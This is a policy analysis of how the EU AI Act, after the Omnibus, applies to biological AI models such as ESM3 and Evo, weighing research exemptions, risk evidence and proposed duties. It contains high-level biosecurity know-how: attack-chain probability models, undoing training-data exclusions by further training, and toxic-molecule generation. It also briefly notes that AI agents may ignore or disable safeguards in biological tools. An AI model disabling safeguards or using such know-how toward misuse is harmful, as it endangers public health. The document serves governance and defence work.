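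The Omnibus also moved machinery largely out of the AI Act and into machinery safety law. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements where the product's own law protects people equally well. But the Omnibus did not amend Article 7, Annex III or the research exemptions, and it does not mention biological models. The delay probably does little harm to biosecurity, since the postponed rules would have covered hardly any of these models.

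The Omnibus also added a ban that is more interesting for biosecurity. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system for that purpose, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union gives data cleaning, refusal training, output filters and usage restrictions as examples of safeguards, and it allows for differences in how providers release their systems, including open-source release.

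This ban applies whether or not a system is general-purpose, and a provider can't avoid it by stating a harmless purpose. A similar rule for dangerous biological designs could cover both narrow and general-purpose tools. It would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a system has produced a forbidden image, but confirming that a new sequence is dangerous might require making it.

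### Exemptions for research and open release

Exemptions narrow the Act further. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Article 2(8) exemption therefore ends at release, while the Article 2(6) exemption can last as long as science remains the model's only purpose.

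Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency rules. It does not cover general-purpose models, whose open-source providers get only the partial relief in Article 53. The exemption changes little for biological systems, because most would have few duties without it. Some downloadable models would not qualify as open source. Qureshi and colleagues describe ESM3's code and weights as carrying a mixture of non-commercial and permissive licences, and the Commission does not accept a non-commercial licence as free and open-source.

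The research exemption matters much more. If ESM3 qualified under Article 2(6), the Act would not apply to it at all, however general the model is.

The drug industry reads the exemption broadly. *Pharmaceutical companies face wait on EU AI regulation question*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports the position of the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA). EFPIA argues that Articles 2(6) and 2(8) exempt AI systems "used solely for the purpose of medicines R&D". It adds that most such systems could not be high-risk anyway, since they fall under neither Annex I nor Annex III, and that medicines law and European Medicines Agency guidance are enough.

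Hopkins reads the exemptions narrowly, as covering models developed only for scientific research and not for commercial applications. On this reading, they do not cover the large ESM3.

Neither reading quite fits the wording. EFPIA's test is how a company uses a system, while Article 2(6) depends on why the system was developed and put into service. An ordinary chatbot would pass EFPIA's test if a drug company used it only for research, even though it wasn't built for science. Recital 25 also weighs against EFPIA's reading, because it keeps other AI systems under the Act even when researchers use them.

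Hopkins contrasts science with commerce, but Article 2(6) does not require research to be non-profit, and companies do a lot of scientific research. EvolutionaryScale could argue that a protein model has science as its sole purpose if only researchers buy it. Hopkins is still more likely to be right about the large ESM3, because "sole purpose" is a strict phrase, EU courts usually interpret exemptions narrowly, and a general protein-design service is also useful for developing industrial products.

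EFPIA's fallback argument is stronger, because most AI for drug research does seem to fall outside the high-risk tier. But that does not settle whether the developers of some of these models have duties under the general-purpose rules.

A university model that a company later adopts shows where the two readings differ:

| Stage | EFPIA's reading | Hopkins's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The university trains a protein model and uses it in its own laboratory | Exempt | Exempt |
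| The university publishes the weights and a web demo for researchers | Exempt | Probably exempt |
| A drug company runs the model in-house to look for medicines | Exempt | Doubtful, because the application is commercial |
| The company sells access to an adapted version | Exempt if customers use it only for medicines research | Not exempt |

*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns that publishing even an online demo can turn a model into an AI system. Doing so may also end the protection of Article 2(8). But a model is placed on the market only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, and a university could reasonably deny that it was engaged in one.

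Losing the exemption matters less than the dispute suggests. The drug company at the third stage is usually only a user. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* treat in-house use as placing a model on the market if, for example, that use is essential to a product or service for others, but only for general-purpose models. At the fourth stage the company is clearly a provider, but it must assess biological risk only if its model is general-purpose and has systemic risk.

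So at every stage, probably nobody has to assess the model's biological risk. An assessment would do the most good just before the university publishes the weights, but even under the narrow reading, the model is probably still exempt at that point.

### Who owes a duty in cases C, D and E

**The narrow predictor (case C).** A model that estimates whether a virus will escape immunity is neither general-purpose nor, in most settings, part of a high-risk system. If its developer adds an interface and offers it to vaccine makers, the developer becomes the provider of a minimal-risk system. The developer's only general duty is then to take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI under Article 4. The Omnibus also weakened this duty.

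If the developer instead markets much the same predictor for choosing a patient's treatment, it might be a medical device that needs outside assessment, which would make it a high-risk system from August 2028. The developer would then have to manage risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. The model would be no more dangerous to the public than before, since only its stated purpose would have changed.

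**The agent (case D).** Of the three developers who may be involved, the language model's provider has the biggest duty. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must assess biological misuse under Article 55, and the European Commission expects it to consider how agents might use the model. A model's autonomy and use of tools are also among the factors that the Commission says can decide whether it has systemic risk. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

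If a different company develops the agent, that company is the provider of a system. It must tell users that they are dealing with AI and support its staff's AI knowledge, but it has no duty to check which biological models the agent can run. The draft high-risk guidelines address systems that form part of a larger one, but according to Cuatrecasas, that guidance is about joint output that materially influences a decision about an individual, such as a job applicant. Designing a protein is not a decision about an individual.

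The biological model's developer probably has no obligations. Article 25(4) requires suppliers of components to agree in writing to give the provider of a high-risk system the information and help it needs. This doesn't apply here because the agent isn't high-risk. Even if it were, the rule exempts public open-source components other than general-purpose models. The language model's provider may therefore have to judge the risk of combining the two models without any right to information about the biological one.

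Under the Omnibus, the AI Office normally supervises both the language model and the agent if the same company or group makes them. Otherwise a national authority supervises the agent.

**The altered general-purpose model (case E).** Someone takes an existing general-purpose model and trains it further on biological data. To judge whether the change is significant enough to make this person the provider of the altered model, the European Commission uses the compute spent on the alteration as an indicator. The modifier becomes a provider if

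C(alteration) > ⅓ × C(original).

In the Commission's rule of thumb for compute, 6 × P × D, further training normally leaves P unchanged. P therefore cancels out, and the rule becomes a comparison of tokens:

D(alteration) > ⅓ × D(original).

If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion additional tokens, equivalent to over six passes through the ESM3 dataset.

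A modifier who cannot know or estimate the original compute uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models. A company could therefore train a systemic-risk model on biology with three times the training compute of the large ESM3 and still stay below the threshold. For another general-purpose model, it could use as much compute as it took to train the medium ESM3.

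The one-third rule is only an indicator, and the Commission could still find that a smaller alteration changed a model's capabilities significantly. It admits that few alterations currently meet the criterion, and it may revise its approach. Compute is a poor guide to biosecurity risk because what a model learns depends on which data it is trained on as well as how much, as the removal of viral data from the open ESM3 model's training set showed.

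The original provider has Article 55 duties if its model has systemic risk, but only paperwork duties if it released a smaller open model. Whoever modifies the model takes on a provider's duties if the modification is above the threshold, and usually has none otherwise. If the original provider did the same biological training itself, the Commission would count the result as the same model, and any Article 55 duties would continue. The duty to assess new biological abilities therefore depends partly on who added them.

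Under Article 25(1), a modifier can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Biological design isn't a high-risk purpose, so this provision won't often apply to modified biological models.

### Powers over systems that present a risk

National market surveillance authorities, which police unsafe products, appear to have a wider power. Since 2 August 2026, Article 79 has let them investigate AI systems that present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The definition of risk, taken from the EU's general market surveillance law, takes account of reasonably foreseeable conditions of use as well as the intended purpose. An authority could plausibly investigate the agent in case D.

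The authority would then have little to enforce. Under the wording in RGPD's *Article 79*, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the AI Act's requirements. Corrective action, which can include withdrawal or recall, follows a finding of non-compliance, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 79*. A system with almost no requirements to meet is therefore unlikely to face such action. If the agent didn't tell users that it was AI, for example, the authority could act, but the developer could fix that with an on-screen notice.

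Article 82 addresses a similar problem, systems that are dangerous even though they comply with the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, as Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* shows. Recital 157 similarly describes the Article 79 procedure as meant for systems that are high-risk, banned or in breach of the transparency rules.

Article 79 applies only to AI systems, so it is even harder to use against a bare model. The hosted ESM3 in case A comes with access controls and filters, so an authority could argue that it is a system. That argument is harder to make for the downloadable weights in case B. The AI Office's exclusive power over models covers only general-purpose ones. If a national authority learned that a specialist model with open weights was dangerous, it would probably have no power under the AI Act to order the developer to take the weights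 down.

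## How much risk biological AI models add

A duty to test or restrict biological AI models would cost developers money and slow down some useful research, so it needs a risk large enough to justify it. The argument for such a duty has four premises:

1. Biological AI models can do things that would help someone cause serious harm.
2. Some of the people who would misuse them could turn the output into working biology.
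3. The models add a lot of risk compared with what those people could already do.
4. Acting on the model reduces that risk.

There is decent evidence that a small share of the models have worrying abilities. The evidence is weakest on how much they add to what existing tools can do, because hardly anyone has measured what skilled people gain from a biological model. A law that only required developers to assess their models would need less evidence to justify it than one that made them restrict access, because assessments are partly meant to find out whether a model adds risk.

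### The chain of steps

Someone planning a biological attack must complete a series of steps, and failing at any of them is usually enough to stop the attack. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, turned this idea into a simple mathematical model. Qureshi and colleagues use a version with seven steps, which begins with the intention to attack and ends with release. If pᵢ is the chance of completing step i after completing all the earlier ones, the chance of completing the whole chain is

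P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇.

Because the chances multiply, modest help at several steps can make a large difference. The numbers in this table are invented to show how.

| Attacker's chances without the tool | What the tool does | P without | P with | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% at every step | Raises four steps to 75% | 0.8% | 4.0% | 5.1 times |
| 90% at six steps, 1% at the seventh | Makes the six easy steps certain | 0.53% | 1.0% | 1.9 times |
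| 90% at six steps, 1% at the seventh | Raises the hard step to 2% | 0.53% | 1.06% | 2 times |

In the first row, no step becomes more than one and a half times as likely to succeed, yet the whole attack becomes five times as likely to succeed. Qureshi and colleagues have roughly this worry about ESM3, which they think could ease four of the seven steps. The other rows show that it also matters which steps a tool eases. When one step is much harder than the rest, a tool that guarantees success at the six easy steps helps slightly less than one that doubles the odds at the hard one. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that the hardest step is the main limit on what an attacker can do.

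In biology the hardest steps are probably physical. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which applies the chain of steps to AI companies' risk thresholds, argues that even very large help with information may barely raise the overall chance of success while the physical steps remain very unlikely to succeed. The absolute increase may be small, but if that help makes one step five times as likely to succeed, the overall chance still rises fivefold, however unlikely the other steps are. That increase could matter if the harm were great enough.

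The paper adds that an attacker may have several ways to complete a step and needs only one of them to work. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance of completing the step is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An analyst who considered only one route would estimate 10% and understate the risk.

Sandberg and Nelson mainly studied who the attacker would be. They assumed that powerful actors are rare and weak ones common, and found that the most likely attacker is a powerful one if the attack requires many steps. Suppose there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that weak actors have a 10% chance of success at each step while strong actors have an 80% chance. With seven steps, the strong actor accounts for about 2,000 times as many expected successes as all the weak actors combined. With only three steps, the weak actors account for about twice as many as the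 strong one.

A tool that let people skip steps could change whom the authorities need to worry about. But making a step easier is different from removing it, and Qureshi and colleagues do not make this distinction when they write that easier steps effectively shorten the chain.

The full risk also depends on how many people try (N) and how much harm a successful attack does (H):

Risk = N × P × H.

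GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* splits the risk into six parameters and draws on past cases, expert interviews and a forecasting survey. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives no values for N or H in biology, which suggests how uncertain they are.

More capable tools won't necessarily raise N. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that AI's help with planning also makes bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks easier, so it doesn't yet give an attacker much more reason to choose biology. That seems plausible for chatbots but is less reassuring for protein or DNA models, which can't help plan a bombing.

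### The case that current models add little

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". Several of them, including the lead author, worked at the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, though their arguments don't depend on where they worked.

Peppin and colleagues' main point about biological models is that a design can't harm anyone until someone makes it. That takes equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up through laboratory work and rarely write down. Using the models well also takes expertise. They therefore think the risk is largely confined to states and other sophisticated users. They cite an estimate that only 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials, though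 that is still a lot of people for security services to watch.

Their table of barriers is also less reassuring than their argument. It rates the barrier to entry as "high" for one of four kinds of work with pathogens and "medium" for the other three.

Peppin and colleagues also doubt how good the models are. They cite studies in which AlphaFold's predicted structures worked less well than experimental ones in the computer searches that drug developers use. They expect progress to be slow and uneven because good biological data is expensive and often proprietary. This part of the review is the most out of date, because the review came out in June 2025, before researchers had reported any of the AI-designed phage genomes.

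The review makes a stronger case that the evidence is limited. Two chatbot studies, with 45 and 100 participants, compared people using a language model with people using only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant uplift. Trials of that size could easily miss a modest effect. Peppin and colleagues cite no comparable trial of biological models. They knew of no case of anyone using such a model to cause real-world harm, and they found a lack of research on how the models affect the whole chain.

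In their review, Peppin and colleagues ask researchers to study how biological tools interact with each stage of the chain, which allows for the possibility that several small gains multiply. Qureshi and colleagues describe them as holding that a tool matters only if it affects the chain "unilaterally", but the review contains no such test.

Peppin and colleagues consider the evidence thin but call dismissing the risk irresponsible. They want more attention on models developed or trained specifically for biology and less on general-purpose models as a whole, which is nearly the reverse of how the AI Act assigns its duties. They also warn against mandating assessments that lack rigour. If they are right, it would be difficult to make EvolutionaryScale test ESM3 because nobody yet has a good enough test. That is a reason to write the duty carefully and to fund better tests.

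### The Global Risk Index

The most systematic attempt to rank the models so far is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, explains how the team chose and scored the tools:

- They defined eight categories, including protein engineering, genome design and the prediction of pathogens' properties.
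- They found 890 tools in the literature, collected another 196 from experts and added 45 through a targeted search. That made 1,131, slightly more than the 1,107 that Chan and colleagues cite.
- They narrowed these to 367 with potential frontier capabilities, and then to 57 that covered a variety of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant abilities.
- They gave each of the 57 a composite score, based on how relevant its abilities were to misuse and how mature and available it was.

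| Rating | Number of tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several of the red tools can do things such as predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The narrow predictor in case C, which the AI Act's general-purpose rules do not cover, has this ability. A tool's breadth is evidently a poor guide to whether biosecurity specialists worry about it.

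Chan and colleagues report that 8 of the 13 tools rated as potentially dangerous (61.5%) were fully open source. The Index team also found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and its accessibility. Developers generally do not seem to have held back the riskier tools.

The 23% figure covers only the 57 tools that the team chose for their advanced capabilities, not biological AI in general. The 13 tools are about 1% of the 1,131, although a closer look at the others might add to the list. The Index also doesn't measure uplift. A red rating is a reason to think that a tool has worrying abilities and is accessible, but an attacker might have got just as far with an older one. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and descriptive, and is building an observatory that will keep the ratings up to date. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate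 their own model's risk.

Few developers seem to have taken precautions. In a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% had any safeguards. Many of the others may not need them, so a separate figure for the riskiest tools would be more useful. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a warning from researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities that developers often release new biological models without even basic safety assessments, which the researchers say would be unacceptable in other parts of the life sciences.

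### AI-designed genomes in the laboratory

Laboratory work gives more direct evidence of what the models can do. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to design the 16 viable bacteriophages, starting from a small, natural phage called ΦX174. Several of the new phages were more infectious than their natural templates, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025). This suggests that the models had learned more than how to make harmless variations on known sequences.

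Designing a phage is still far from designing a human pathogen. Chan and colleagues cite later work in which Evo 2's viable phages stayed evolutionarily close to known sequences. Other researchers found that its output poorly reproduces the long-range organisation of natural genomes. To cause a catastrophe, a virus would also need traits such as efficient replication in people and the ability to spread between them, and a new sequence may have none of these.

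No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. This is only weak evidence that it can't be done, because responsible researchers wouldn't try. Chan and colleagues see a nearer danger, which is that AI could rewrite known hazards as unfamiliar sequences that synthesis screening might miss.

Much older and narrower models can raise concern too. Chan and colleagues describe researchers who redirected a drug-discovery model and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including some known toxic agents. Someone would still have had to make and test the molecules, but the example suggests that a model's ordinary purpose is a poor guide to its possible uses.

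### What people gain from AI

The newest evaluations mostly test chatbots and agents, so they provide only indirect evidence about biological AI models, but they help show where the remaining barriers are.

In a randomised study of 153 people, published in February 2026, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete virology-related laboratory tasks, though it helped them make modestly more progress on them. In another 2026 study, novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Chan and colleagues, who report both results, conclude that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

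The contrast supports Peppin and colleagues on laboratory skill, at least for novices. But language models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so the laboratory result may already be out of date. A later analysis that Chan and colleagues cite also argues that researchers overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier, because current models can guide a user accurately through advanced virology. Novices need more than accurate guidance, though, and the analysis did not test whether people succeed with it.

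*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) similarly distinguishes gaining knowledge from gaining the ability to do the work. It found few public attempts to measure the second kind of uplift in working laboratories.

Automation could lower the barrier posed by physical laboratory work. In ABC-Bench, a set of biology tasks for AI agents, every agent tested did better than the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. The researchers tested some of the output in three laboratory experiments, and scripts written by an OpenAI model correctly directed a robot to assemble DNA. Assembling DNA is far simpler than making a virus, but it is part of the physical work, where sceptics expect AI to help least.

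Agents may also weaken the argument that biological models are too hard for most people to use. The Frontier Model Forum says that agents in recent evaluations could already choose among several biological tools and use them for initial tasks. If so, the language model in case D supplies some of the expertise that Peppin and colleagues expected a user to need.

A regulator assessing the large ESM3 would most want to know how much more trained molecular biologists can do with it than with older tools. No trial of this seems to have been published, and the nearest substitute is ordinary performance data. AlphaProteo, a protein-design model, designed proteins that attached to seven target proteins 3 to 300 times more strongly than those from earlier methods. Better models clearly help skilled people in legitimate work, and it would be surprising if none of that help carried over to misuse. But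 binding strength is only one property of one kind of molecule, and nobody can convert an improvement in it into a change in P.

Expert opinion fills some of the gap, though not very well. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists. According to Bettelheim and Owens, 70% of them thought AI was already making bioweapon development meaningfully more likely, or would be within two to three years. The question was about AI in general, and the experts' main concern was lower barriers for less-skilled actors and states, which Sandbrink associated more with chatbots than with biological models.

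### Whether acting on the model helps

Even if a model is dangerous, it may be the wrong place to intervene. Evo 2's developers left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of SARS-CoV-2 that evade immunity. Excluding the data had therefore made misuse harder but still possible. Anyone repeating this further training would need suitable data and some skill, which may stop a novice but probably not a state laboratory.

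Access controls also have limits. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that between December and August it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Bettelheim and Owens report that the company did not regard these cases as evidence of an imminent threat, but did conclude that state actors of concern are behind significant dual-use research and "routinely evade our access controls". The cases involved Claude, a general-purpose model, but they are relevant to the premise that capable users exist, because some of the people a developer would most want to keep out evidently have the skills and institutions to use what they get.

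The Frontier Model Forum says that AI agents may ignore or disable safeguards inside an individual biological tool, or help users rebuild functions that the tool's developer withheld. It recommends safeguards at several points, including the language model, the agent, the biological tool and DNA synthesis.

RAND takes a similarly broad approach in an August 2026 report. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises the report's nine measures, which include protecting biological tools and datasets, keeping dangerous materials from attackers and improving detection. RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, since an attack that would achieve little is less attractive to attackers.

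The chain model gives a reason to combine such measures. If a control on the model halves an attacker's chance of success at one step and a control on materials halves it at another, the overall chance falls to a quarter of what it was. An imperfect safeguard can therefore be worth having, provided that the same method doesn't defeat both controls. The case for controls on the model is strongest when they impose little burden and the developer still controls access, as with the large ESM3 on EvolutionaryScale's servers. Once the weights are public, most of the protection has to come from measures at later steps in the chain.

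### Accidents

The risks discussed so far involve deliberate attacks. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (Sudarshan and Hersman, August 2026) argues that policymakers should pay more attention to accidents. Laboratory accidents have long caused harm in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments, so the number of accidents could rise even if no single experiment became more dangerous. Sudarshan and Hersman are particularly concerned about a "gray zone" of hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and newcomers who mean no harm but work with dangerous materials at the margins of normal safety rules.

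An accident also takes fewer steps than an attack, because nobody has to intend harm, make a weapon or plan a release. The people involved often have a laboratory already. The objection that most users couldn't produce a working version of a design is therefore much weaker for accidents.

However, most accidents do far less damage than a successful attack could. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* acknowledges this and calls biosafety a foundation for targeted measures against misuse, not a substitute for them. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that deliberate misuse is much more likely than a well-intentioned accident to cause a catastrophe that kills a substantial fraction of humanity. Both views can be right, and how much weight accidents deserve in a duty depends on whether lawmakers want to reduce total harm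 or only the most severe harm.

If the duty covers accidents, a developer can't meet it just by keeping out malicious users. It would also have to consider what honest users might do with a design that their laboratory can't safely handle. Sudarshan and Hersman propose requiring users to have a biosafety certificate, or a similar assurance, for managed access to models with sufficiently high-risk biological abilities. EvolutionaryScale could require this for the large ESM3, but nobody would check certificates when someone downloaded the open version.

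Most of the work in their other priorities would fall to people who don't develop models. They want a central register of AI-related biological incidents and near misses, and they want insurers, funders and investors to consider biosafety standards. They also want containment standards for automated laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review. A developer's assessment could still cover accidents with little extra work, since the Code of Practice for general-purpose models already treats accidents and attacks as a single risk.

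## What duties to assess and limit risk would consist of

A developer could owe five separate duties: to evaluate a model's hazardous capabilities before release, to leave sensitive data out of its training, to restrict access to it, to keep its weights secure, and to monitor its use and report incidents. Most of these ideas have been around for a while. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) already proposed risk assessment, access management and cybersecurity, and some developers now do several of these things voluntarily. Open release affects each duty differently:

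| Duty | When the developer acts | What is left of it once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate capabilities | Before release | The results, until someone alters the model |
| Leave out sensitive data | Before training | The effect, until someone trains the model on similar data |
| Restrict access | At release and afterwards | Nothing |
| Secure the weights | From training onwards | Nothing |
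| Monitor use and report incidents | After release | Only what outsiders notice and report |

### From a pledge to a proposed law

In March 2024 a group of protein-design researchers launched a set of voluntary commitments called Responsible AI x Biodesign. Signatories promised to develop tests for dangerous capabilities in models, run those tests before release, and buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. The pledge has ten commitments and had 186 signatories by April 2025, according to *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a report for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US non-profit.

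The pledge has had little effect that is visible from outside. In 2025 Pannu and colleagues knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures. The pledge didn't promise such assessments, so this doesn't mean that signatories broke it. But few developers say much publicly about biosecurity. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) gathered only about 10 to 20 examples of developers' statements and practices in its first draft. Protein designers also disagree about how much risk there is to guard against. At a follow-up workshop in January 2025, several argued that a model's designs are not hazards until someone physically makes them.

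*AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) called the pledge a crucial first step but argued that it could not stand alone, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, most model developers are not biosecurity experts, and there was no standard way to assess the risk. Society doesn't rely on voluntary promises to protect people in medical experiments or to contain live Ebola virus, and the article argued that it shouldn't here either. Three of the people who wrote it had helped to create Evo, so the proposal came partly from within the field.

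They proposed that the United States give a federal agency legal power over a narrow class of advanced biological models. The process would work roughly like this:

1. Before release, the model goes through an independent biosafety and biosecurity evaluation.
2. The evaluators compare the results with thresholds that officials set in advance.
3. If the model crosses a threshold, officials decide whether to impose safety measures, such as allowing access only through an API. They start from a presumption in favour of openness.

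The rules would cover companies as well as government-funded laboratories. The article predicted that the models of 2024 would pass. It argued for acting early because researchers would soon be able to generate far more data on what makes pathogens dangerous.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biological weapons scholar, objected that regulators first need to understand what the models can really do (Axios, *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, 2024). This is a good reason not to restrict models now, but a weaker reason not to evaluate them, since evaluations are one of the main ways to get that understanding.

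Much of the later work has added detail. In December 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), where several of the article's authors worked, asked the US AI Safety Institute for a standard set of evaluations, ways to check whether safeguards work, and policies for sharing weights. Other groups have since worked on data and managed access.

### Evaluating a model before release

An evaluator first has to decide which capabilities matter. Pannu and colleagues recommend testing for capabilities, such as making a virus more transmissible, instead of working through a list of pathogens. A list is easier to follow, but it could miss a model that helps give a dangerous trait to an organism not on the list. They would start with capabilities that could lead to pandemics, because an outbreak can keep growing, while a toxin harms only the people exposed to it.

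The evaluator then needs a test that is safe to run. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues suggest harmless stand-ins, such as checking how much of the work an AI-controlled laboratory can do by itself when making a benign microbe. The usual performance measures for design models don't translate easily into risk. Rivera gives the example of a score for how well a model's ranking of designs matches laboratory results. A high score means the model ranks designs well, but it doesn't show how much further a malicious user would get with its help. Rivera wants tests closer to uplift studies, and warns that biological models differ so much in inputs and outputs that a single test set would be hard to write.

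Biohub, which has taken over the ESM models from EvolutionaryScale, provides the most detailed recent example of voluntary evaluation. On 27 May 2026, Biohub (2026) announced a new generation of protein models. *A world model of protein biology* explains that a safety team assessed every part of the release for both accidents and misuse, compared it with existing open-source tools, and tested how much it helped with specific tasks relevant to misuse. Biohub then published the weights of its 6-billion-parameter language model, ESMC, and of ESMFold2, a structure predictor that researchers can also use for design. The evaluation details are in an appendix to the scientific paper.

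That is much more than most developers do, but a legal duty would probably have to change two things. First, Biohub judged its own models, whereas the 2024 proposal called for independent evaluators. Second, comparing a new model with existing tools is a sensible way to measure uplift, but each open release raises the baseline for the next one. A series of developers could each truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total increase became large. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing new models with the tools available at a fixed date.

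Experience with general-purpose models suggests that a duty to evaluate would not be enough on its own. Evaluations under Article 55 are hard to compare, which GovAI attributes to differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats. If one company compares its model with an internet search and another with its own previous model, the AI Office can't tell which company's model adds more risk. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift, and wants providers to state in advance what they will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. Some of its nine recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code of Practice.

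These problems would be worse for biological models, which have fewer shared tests. The outside experts who will work on general-purpose models for the AI Office include SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation that will develop biological threat evaluations. SecureBio assessed one general-purpose model before its release partly with four sets of written questions, which would be useless for testing the protein model ESM3.

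Evaluation burdens researchers more through the time and expertise it requires than through limits on their work. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) say that a good assessment draws on knowledge of how weapons programmes work and who might attack, which many developers don't have. To make assessment easier, they list misuse scenarios for eight types of tool and three factors that raise the risk: new experimental data, the ability to produce novel designs, and breadth. Universities could also take on some of the work. In *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks*, Hattab (2026) adapts a three-phase institutional review in which researchers identify risks, weigh them against benefits, and revisit the decision as the project changes. A small laboratory could manage that, though its results would be even harder to compare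 than those of the large AI companies.

### Leaving sensitive data out of training

A developer can limit what a model learns by choosing its training data. EvolutionaryScale excluded viral data from the training set of the open version of ESM3, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords out of the part of the model that describes what a protein does. The training data for Evo and Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and plants.

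The exclusions weakened the models on viral tasks but, Rivera reports, did not significantly harm the general performance of Evo or the open ESM3. But later studies suggest that further training can partly reverse an exclusion once a model's weights are public.

Filtering data is cheap for the developer because it needs no servers and no staff to check users. The burden falls mostly on researchers who study viruses, because data that could help someone enhance a pathogen also helps others design vaccines and treatments. Rivera therefore thinks developers should filter data where appropriate but not rely on filtering as their main safeguard.

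In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose controlling some of the data used to train models. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much a model is likely to learn from each type about the traits that make viruses dangerous. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. For the most sensitive levels, they recommend trusted research environments, in which approved scientists send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results can leave. A model trained there on highly hazardous data would have to stay there. Health researchers already use similar systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

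This approach could make open release safer. If the data needed to undo a model's filtering is hard to get, there is less reason to withhold the weights. More than 100 researchers have endorsed data controls of this kind, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that the controls would apply only to a narrow band of data.

The framework has two limits. It concentrates on new data because nobody can recall data that is already public. It also assumes that models need laboratory measurements of how viruses behave to gain the most worrying abilities. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues acknowledge that some existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revising if large models could learn enough that way.

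Most of the work would fall on whoever holds the data, so a duty on model developers could cover only part of it. That duty could require developers to record which data they left out and why, and to use restricted data only under the agreed conditions. The EBRC has moved in a similar direction. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes a managed access framework for American biological data, partly because the data is now so scattered that scientists have trouble combining it. A well-run system could therefore benefit researchers who pass its checks by making data easier to combine.

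### Restricting access

With an API, unlike a download, the developer can refuse requests, limit their number or cut someone off. Carter and Butchello build their scheme around this difference, with stricter checks for riskier tools and for fuller access:

| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
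| 3 (medium) | Such users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Such users with a specific project that needs it | Such users with a reason to use the tool |

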